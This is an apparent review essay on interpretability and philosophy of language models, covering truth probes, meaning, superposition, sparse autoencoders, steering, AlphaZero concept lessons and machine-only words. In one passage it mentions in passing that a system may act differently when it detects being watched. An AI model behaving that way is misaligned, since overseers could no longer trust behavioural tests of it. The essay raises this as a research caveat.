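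Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that truth probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A representation of something the model merely accepts could also guide its output, appear in many domains and be fairly consistent, and so largely meet all four conditions. To separate belief from acceptance in a person, we change the stakes or the evidence and see which makes a difference. Truth probes use a set of sentences labelled true and false, which doesn't vary the stakes or the evidence.

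Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour. They draw on research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had mapped the fishes' responses to signals that covered the whole body, but they learned only by watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly come from communication and that prey affects a smaller area. When they tested smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They could then learn whether to trust the model without first settling whether it has beliefs.

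The objection is fair against existing probes, but it isn't a reason to prefer behavioural evidence to internal evidence. A researcher could run a probe while changing the stakes. The flattery experiment is a step in that direction, since the same question gets a different answer when a confident user is present. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence also has weaknesses. For example, a system may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. A large enough lookup table would also pass every behavioural test they could devise. They don't propose giving up internal methods altogether, and their fish example supports using both kinds of evidence.

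Behaviour probably matters more for desires than for beliefs. Chalmers points out that researchers can train a probe for beliefs if they know which statements are true, but they have no independent list of a model's goals to use as labels. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a desire. On a simple view, a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a broader test that also considers whether the system tends to take pleasure in the thing, think it good and notice information about it. The system needs to show enough of these signs, but not all of them. They conclude that language models have desires, but a model could pass the simple test and do poorly on the broader one, because it is unclear what would count as a model taking pleasure in something.

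### Whether the words mean anything

Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker's sentences mean something and tries to discover what. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning, because a speaker's words have literal meaning only if she has certain intentions, and language models can't have them.

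In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a woman named Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners have every reason to take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her remark true, but most people would say that what she said is false. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to connect her words with the conventions of a particular one. She needn't do so consciously, and it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

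Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that meaning requires intentions. They hold that a name in a system's output can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue similarly that someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention too. Someone who hears "Peano" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the mathematician when she uses it. They add that a model trained on text about many people called Muhammad might refer to a famous boxer when it tells a customer of that name his credit score. This is a good objection to relying only on the main causal source in the training data, though a defender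 could also count what the model has read in the current conversation.

Simon Goldstein and Herrmann's co-author Benjamin Levinstein disagree with the other premise. They argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories of representation, and it may be a short step from there to beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons to think that models have no such states. One is that developers train models to predict fragments of text, so any beliefs the models have would be about fragments. Another is that a model receives "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant.

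Neither reason is strong. Herrmann and Levinstein answer the first by pointing out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. The second is true only of the model's input. Each layer adds information from earlier words, so the activation for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket.

Their best argument resembles Putnam's permutation argument. Imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on the community's writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so nothing in its weights can reflect what the words mean. A child in that community would turn out differently from an English-speaking child because she would also see what people were talking about. This is a serious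 difficulty for a model that learns only from text, but less serious for one that also learns from pictures, because swapping the meanings of "bridge" and "recipe" would change which pictures accompany the words.

People still learn a great deal from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one, though the ant said nothing. Similarly, readers of a chatbot's output pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation they are likely to learn most from.

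If they are right, Davidson's interpreter can't start interpreting a language model, because the model holds no sentences true. Lewis's interpreter could still look for beliefs and desires before turning to language, but by the same argument she shouldn't expect to find beliefs about bats or Paris. An internal representation that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions would be strong evidence that she could find such beliefs, but the truth probes haven't yet found one.

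## Superposition: many features in few dimensions

Researchers look for truth along a direction in activation space rather than in a single neuron, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would respond only to red, another to left-facing curves and another to dog snouts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in image networks are this selective, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

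Their explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only have to be *nearly* at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can store far more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. A feature for suspension bridges, for instance, is inactive on most sentences.

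### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on a very small network. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

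Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ points along each of these directions, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each reading. ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave one network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite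 directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

### Two features on one line

The simplest case has two features and one dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. The network stores only the difference between the two features.

| Input | $h$ | Readings before ReLU | Rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
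| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when only that feature is active. When both are active at the same strength, they cancel out and the network recovers neither. When their strengths differ, the network recovers only the stronger one, in a weakened form.

If two features are independently active 5% of the time, both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. If the network instead gives the whole dimension to one feature, it loses the other whenever that feature is active, which is 5% of the time. For two equally important features, each active with probability $p$, the average squared error without a bias is $p/3$ if the network drops one and $p^2/3$ if it stores both. At 5%, storing both gives one-twentieth of the error. Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly from one solution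 to the other as sparsity or importance changes.

### Five features in a pentagon

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Suppose every direction has length 1, there is no bias, and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. The reading for feature 1 is then 1, and the reading for each of its two neighbours is cos 72°, or about 0.31, although both are inactive. The other two readings are cos 144°, or about −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A trained network reduces the false readings with a slightly negative bias and lengthens its directions a little to compensate.

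The interference is worse when features 1 and 3 are both fully active. They partly cancel, so each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so it has the strongest reading, 0.62, even though it is inactive. But if each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs.

The pentagon also shows why one neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The network's two neurons are the two numbers in $h$. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first neuron has the value 1 for that feature, 0.31 for two of the others and −0.81 for the remaining two, so all five features affect it. In some layers of real networks, the axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate every activation and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes.

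Interference can also mislead someone who reads the weights. In the pentagon, $W^\top W$ links each feature to its neighbours with a strength of 0.31, but these links do nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such links a central obstacle to moving from explaining single responses to explaining the whole model.

It is unclear how much of this geometry carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of it was specific to their toy model, because real features differ in importance and tend to occur together. Theorists are still working out the simpler case where all features are equally important. For that case, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that store every feature in overlapping directions from those that store only some features this way and drop the rest.

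### Features that are curved

A sparse autoencoder is designed to undo superposition by assuming that few features are active at once. In the pentagon, the activation (0.19, 0.59) could come from feature 2 at strength 0.62 or from features 1 and 3 at full strength. The autoencoder selects the first explanation because it uses fewer dictionary items, which is usually correct. But this method also assumes that each feature has a single direction.

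Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary entries and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. Each circle lies in a plane, so it is still linear in a broad sense, but no single direction captures it.

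They then asked Mistral 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and it answered 31 correctly. When they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average, the answers changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer. So the model uses the information on the circle.

However, the model may not calculate by moving around the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August. The model appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The circle seems to record which month the question mentions, while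 the model seems to add using a different representation, which it also uses for plain numbers.

The circle may also not be continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the space between two days represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured shifts of at most 6.3° for clock times, compared with gaps of 44° to 60° between days. Phrases like "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equal move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

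Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the two days, rather than settling between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Weekdays are separate to begin with, so the result might be different for colours or temperatures. Still, an interpreter who draws a smooth curve through seven points could assign meanings to the positions in between that the network doesn't use.

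### Dictionaries that disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that some entries in a larger dictionary are new, but others are combinations of entries in a smaller one. This is evidence against there being one correct list of a network's features, because larger dictionaries should get closer to such a list. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single entry. The sparsity penalty favours the second description, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

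They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary items of the first. It broke the item for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So an item in a large dictionary isn't necessarily a basic unit. They are unsure whether basic units exist.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an entry as shared if its direction was within about 45° of its counterpart's in the other dictionary. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the others were still interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

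Dictionaries disagree less in some settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others. Their model and dictionaries were much smaller than the Llama ones, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Most entries reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable entries mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable entries, even when only a quarter as many stable entries were removed.

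Curved features may account for some of the disagreement. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can cover a curve with several entries, each active along one stretch. The curve can be divided in many equally good ways, so two autoencoders can produce different entries for the same feature. The researchers found that, in practice, autoencoders often cover curves with redundant entries that are hard to understand one at a time.

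### What a dictionary leaves out

The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. Some of the difference is imprecision, but Leask and colleagues showed that some of it is missing information. They added entries to a small dictionary from a larger one, choosing entries that had no close match in the small one. This tended to improve the small dictionary's reconstructions, so the added entries must have captured information it lacked. In earlier work they cite, a larger dictionary had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not.

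A researcher could label every entry in a dictionary with an ordinary English phrase and still not know whether the remainder of the activation contained a concept she had no phrase for. A larger dictionary would recover some of the remainder, but it would also add more combinations like "blue square". An autoencoder is also poorly suited to a feature that is active most of the time, because using an entry on almost every input adds to the sparsity penalty.

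### Whether steering works

If a feature is a direction, adding that direction to an activation should strengthen the feature. This is called steering, and it works well enough on average that researchers use it to control models, but its effects vary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The steering direction for a behaviour is the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. Some behaviours responded well to steering and others hardly at all, and on some questions steering can have the opposite effect to the one intended.

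Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer separated cleanly along the average difference. This is probably because a straight line approximates some behaviours better than others. Seven wordings of the training prompts gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, and these worked about equally well, so it is hard to regard any one of them as *the* direction for that behaviour.

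Steering a model's activations along a curve can work better than pushing them in a straight line. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. They argue that steering with a single dictionary entry often fails because it pushes the activation off the curve. But Gupta and colleagues found that moving activations around the weekday circle changed the output fairly smoothly near the end of the network, whereas near the start it caused sudden jumps from one day to the next. So smooth steering isn't good evidence that the network represents intermediate values.

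### Strange code and strange content

Superposition makes a network's code hard to read without making what it encodes any less familiar, just as compressing a cookery book makes the text unreadable but leaves the recipes unchanged. The toy model's equations don't depend on what the features are. The five corners of the pentagon could stand for cats, bridges, rain, sarcasm and French verbs, or for five properties that no human has ever thought of, and the network would store them in the same way.

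Researchers studying the weekday code, for example, have disagreed about whether it is a circle or a set of spokes and whether the network calculates with it, but they agree that it represents days of the week. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) accordingly treats the shape of a representation and whether it can be translated into human concepts as separate questions.

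A simple code can also have unfamiliar content. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it learned a feature for an important chemical structure unknown to science, people might not understand the feature at first, even if it had its own neuron.

Superposition makes false alarms about alien concepts likely. A neuron that responds to cats, bridges and French verbs looks as if it represents an alien category, but if it is one axis of a space with more features than dimensions, the network represents three ordinary things.

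### If no dictionary is privileged

This distinction between code and content assumes there is a fact about what the content is. One could object that the content depends on the dictionary. If one dictionary describes an activation as "Einstein" and another as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and nothing makes either correct, there may be no fact about which of these the network represents, just as Quine argued that there is no fact about whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit-parts.

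Describing an activation as "Einstein" isn't equivalent to describing it as "famous" plus "German" plus "scientist", because Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. If the network uses the activation to answer questions about relativity correctly, and wouldn't do so for Planck, the second description leaves something out, and a researcher can discover this by experiment. "Blue square" and "blue" plus "square", however, are equivalent, because each tells us everything the other does. There may well be no fact about which of those is the network's real unit, but there is still a fact about the content, since under either description the network represents a blue square and not a red circle.

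Similarly, two surveyors can lay different grids over an island and give every village different coordinates without changing the distances between villages. If disagreements between dictionaries are like this, the content is whatever stays the same when we switch from one dictionary to another. Bhalla and colleagues' curves fit this picture, because different sets of entries can cover the same curve.

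The picture fits Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable entries less well. They found that these entries, which rarely reappear individually, still occupy much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. By their measure, that region has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so we learn very little about an entry from knowing that it lies there. The objection still has some force for this part of the network, though each of these entries has little effect on what the model does.

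Even there, a correct dictionary could exist without training singling it out, so the objection doesn't establish that there is no fact to find. Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial activations from features they had chosen, so there was a correct answer. Different autoencoders found the right region but recovered different individual features in it, which showed only that the method couldn't find the answer. But nobody chose a language model's features, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model has a correct dictionary.

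A researcher who can't label a dictionary entry should therefore check whether another dictionary breaks it into parts she recognises, just as the pentagon's first neuron breaks into five ordinary features. If it does, she has no reason to think the content is strange. If the entry keeps reappearing in dictionaries with different starting numbers and sizes, doesn't break into familiar parts, and affects the model's behaviour when she changes it, then her choice of dictionary no longer explains why she can't label it.

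## Concepts in networks that people lack

A dictionary entry that passes these checks may represent something people have no concept for. Researchers have found several things in networks that looked foreign at first, some much more foreign than others. One network that does arithmetic uses trigonometry. The chess program AlphaZero uses strategies that surprise grandmasters, who can apparently learn some of them. Other features help a network do its job but make little sense to people. Nobody has found a representation that people could never understand, though Pierucci and colleagues think language models may contain some.

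### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to do these sums, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. It had evidently learned a general method, which the researchers worked out.

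The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It stores this position as a sine and a cosine. To add $a$ and $b$, whose angles we can call $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it combines their sines and cosines using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

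Then it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The correct answer scores 1, the maximum value of a cosine.

One circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one. On the circle with $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the circle with $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

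The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, and when they instead removed all the others, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also replaced the network's final scores with the ones their formula predicts, which cut the error on new pairs to about a fifth.

Nobody adds like this, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method, because every step uses concepts that people already had. Networks that learn this task don't all use the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits by changing the training settings.

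Multiplication was harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues had found their circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. When other researchers applied the same tool to networks that multiply modulo a prime, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of tool. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

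| Power | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write them as powers of 3, $3^2$ and $3^3$, add the exponents, and look up $3^5$, which is 5. The network uses the same trick to turn multiplication into addition. If a researcher orders the numbers by exponent instead of size before looking for waves, only a few frequencies remain. For some time the network appeared to be doing something foreign, but mathematicians already had the right concept and hadn't thought to apply it.

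### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be decoded from the network's activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

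AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues began with positions in which AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version of it chose different moves. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it rejected, and searched for a direction in activation space along which the chosen one scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. This produced many directions, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

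To find the useful concepts, the researchers tried teaching them to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining direction could be reconstructed consistently better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and dropped the 27.1% that failed.

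Four grandmasters, all of them among the world's strongest players, then took lessons in what was left. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The grandmaster solved a set of puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

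Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The fourth player's gain of 6 points is consistent with a score of 7 out of 16, whereas a score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. Altogether the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

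These numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, results rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The improvement is probably not luck, but it is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

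It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The main paper describes no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison for the AI student, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions. The grandmasters may have improved simply because seeing a dozen surprising solutions led them to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level search for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but a control group would have been much more convincing.

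One of their examples illustrates what there was to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn would advance to attack it, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose the game if the pawn had stayed where it was.

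Chess players have long known how to provoke a pawn and sacrifice a queen, so what seems new is when AlphaZero combines such ideas. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also describe a failed lesson in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the paper. The concept involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards. The researchers also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

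The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions, much as Quine's linguist could if she settled in the village. It helped that they and AlphaZero were playing the same game and trying to win. However, the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. The trial with the AI student would probably have removed any concepts that were hard to teach before the grandmasters saw them.

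### Features that people don't use

Adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier label it a gibbon, although people see no difference. Such adversarial examples could mean that networks learn faulty concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes another explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. On their view, the classifier relies partly on non-robust features. These are patterns that people don't use but that predict the right label in ordinary pictures, including ones the network hasn't seen before. A tiny change to the picture can disrupt them.

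A network that sorts sweaters from shoes could use their shape, which defines them, or laces, which people also notice. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters. People seldom rely on texture, probably because other features are easier to see from a distance. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful features of this kind than features people use.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such features. Cameron Buckner thinks they could improve our understanding of natural kinds, the categories that exist independently of human purposes. Florian Boge denies that networks learn concepts. He thinks they develop stand-ins that work like concepts in certain situations but lack a concept's connections to other concepts. He allows that some of these could stand in for scientific concepts that people haven't discovered. Freiesleben's own objection is that the networks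 give features the wrong weights. The animal's shape should override even a very gibbon-like texture.

So far, this evidence shows that networks can make good use of features people overlook, but not that people *lack* the concepts for them. A knitter has words for the textures of sweaters, even if she recognises a sweater by its sleeves. The noise on the panda is harder to describe, but that may be mainly because nobody can see it, and people understand ultraviolet light quite well without seeing it. Freiesleben regards it as an open question whether people could understand non-robust features, and that seems right.

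### Odd synonyms and new words

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a made-up word to Gemma, a small language model. They adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the word, until asking for an answer described by that word reliably produced a single sentence. When they then asked the model for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack".

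Hewitt and colleagues found that asking Gemma for "a lack answer", a phrase no English speaker would use, cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma gave little more than a list of ingredients. The same request cut the median answer from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

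The paper describes this as an informal experiment. It compared asking for "a lack answer" with making no request, so other odd requests might also have shortened the answers. Both models come from Google, and similar training could explain why the word works on both.

They also ran more systematic tests, training new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or very long ones. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the intended behaviour each request closed. The new words closed 92% of it on average. The model's own longer descriptions of those words closed 83%, but the first synonym it offered closed only 25%. So the model could usually explain in ordinary English what a new word did, if it had enough room.

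Even if the effect of "lack" holds up, the concept involved is brevity, which everyone has, and only the word is strange. Superposition similarly makes a network's code hard to read without making the content unfamiliar. Words that a model invents are even weaker evidence of concepts that people lack. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word for child-appropriate answers into Mistral 7B. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it occasionally produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had rarely if ever appeared in replies during training.

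Hewitt and colleagues trained another word that is a better candidate for an unfamiliar concept. It refers to answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. People can state this property in a line, but they would struggle to tell which of two answers has more of it. By contrast, a grandmaster can start to apply one of the chess concepts before anybody can state it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin words for machine concepts. They mention the "sentiment neuron", which researchers named for the way its activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded everybody that what the neuron tracked might differ from what people call sentiment. New words can also be combined with old ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

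One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing language might capture any concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, but point out how awkward it would be to explain what a house is every time one came up. A serious limitation, which they also accept, is that people can have a word for something without understanding it. We could name a direction "flurg", after the angels' word, and still not know what it represents. A new word becomes useful once somebody has learned when to apply it, which is harder than coining it.

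### Representations without a translation

Pierucci and colleagues go further and define xeno-representations as the distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to concepts available to them.

It isn't clear whether this definition requires xeno-representations to be untranslatable. Its proponents contrast them with discoveries that people can understand once somebody presents them, which suggests that it does. But one of their examples is a regularity that people could describe completely, and they hope that researchers will eventually translate some of the others. The term therefore covers both non-human concepts that people could learn and representations that nobody could ever translate. Finding many of the first kind would not show that any of the second kind exist.

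Their examples are all hypothetical, as they say. One is a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. Another responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. All four involve an expectation that turns out to be wrong, but the model might be tracking something more exact that people have no concept for.

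They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Activation space has a midpoint between any two points, but Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is of interest only if the model uses it. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Gupta and colleagues found that a model made almost no use of the positions between neighbouring days of the week, even though those days are far more closely related than love and logic.

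Networks whose inputs people can't sense may be a better place to look for concepts that people lack. An electronic nose, for example, feeds a network the readings of several gas sensors as they change over time. The network may well group smells in ways that no person would, though a chemist might still be able to say what the smells in a group have in common.

The most useful part of the proposal is the distinction between locating a representation and saying what it means. In 1967 astronomers could point to a pulsing radio source and time its pulses before anyone knew that it was a spinning neutron star. A researcher could likewise specify a direction exactly, measure when it is active and change it, all without having any idea what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues suggest searching for representations that meet three criteria:

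- Researchers can find the same structure again in different contexts.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give poor or shifting answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

They also recommend that researchers compare the effect of changing the candidate with the effect of changing random directions by a similar amount, and test the candidate on data that wasn't used to find it. These precautions would rule out many false alarms.

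But the final criterion only shows that people have failed to find a meaning so far. The networks that multiply modulo a prime would probably have met all three criteria. They solved their task reliably, so something in them was stable and had effects, and researchers couldn't make sense of it with the usual tool. It later turned out to be a discrete logarithm. The criteria could produce a good list of things to study, but they can't show whether a representation is untranslatable or just hasn't been translated yet.

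### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that some distinctions have no description. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of states that a network could be in at one point in its computation. Any property of those states picks out a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, namely the states that have it. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that it has so many subsets that not even an infinite list could include them all. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and one can list those, starting with the shortest. There are therefore more properties than descriptions:

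$$|\text{descriptions}| \leq |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Here $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of whole numbers and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$.

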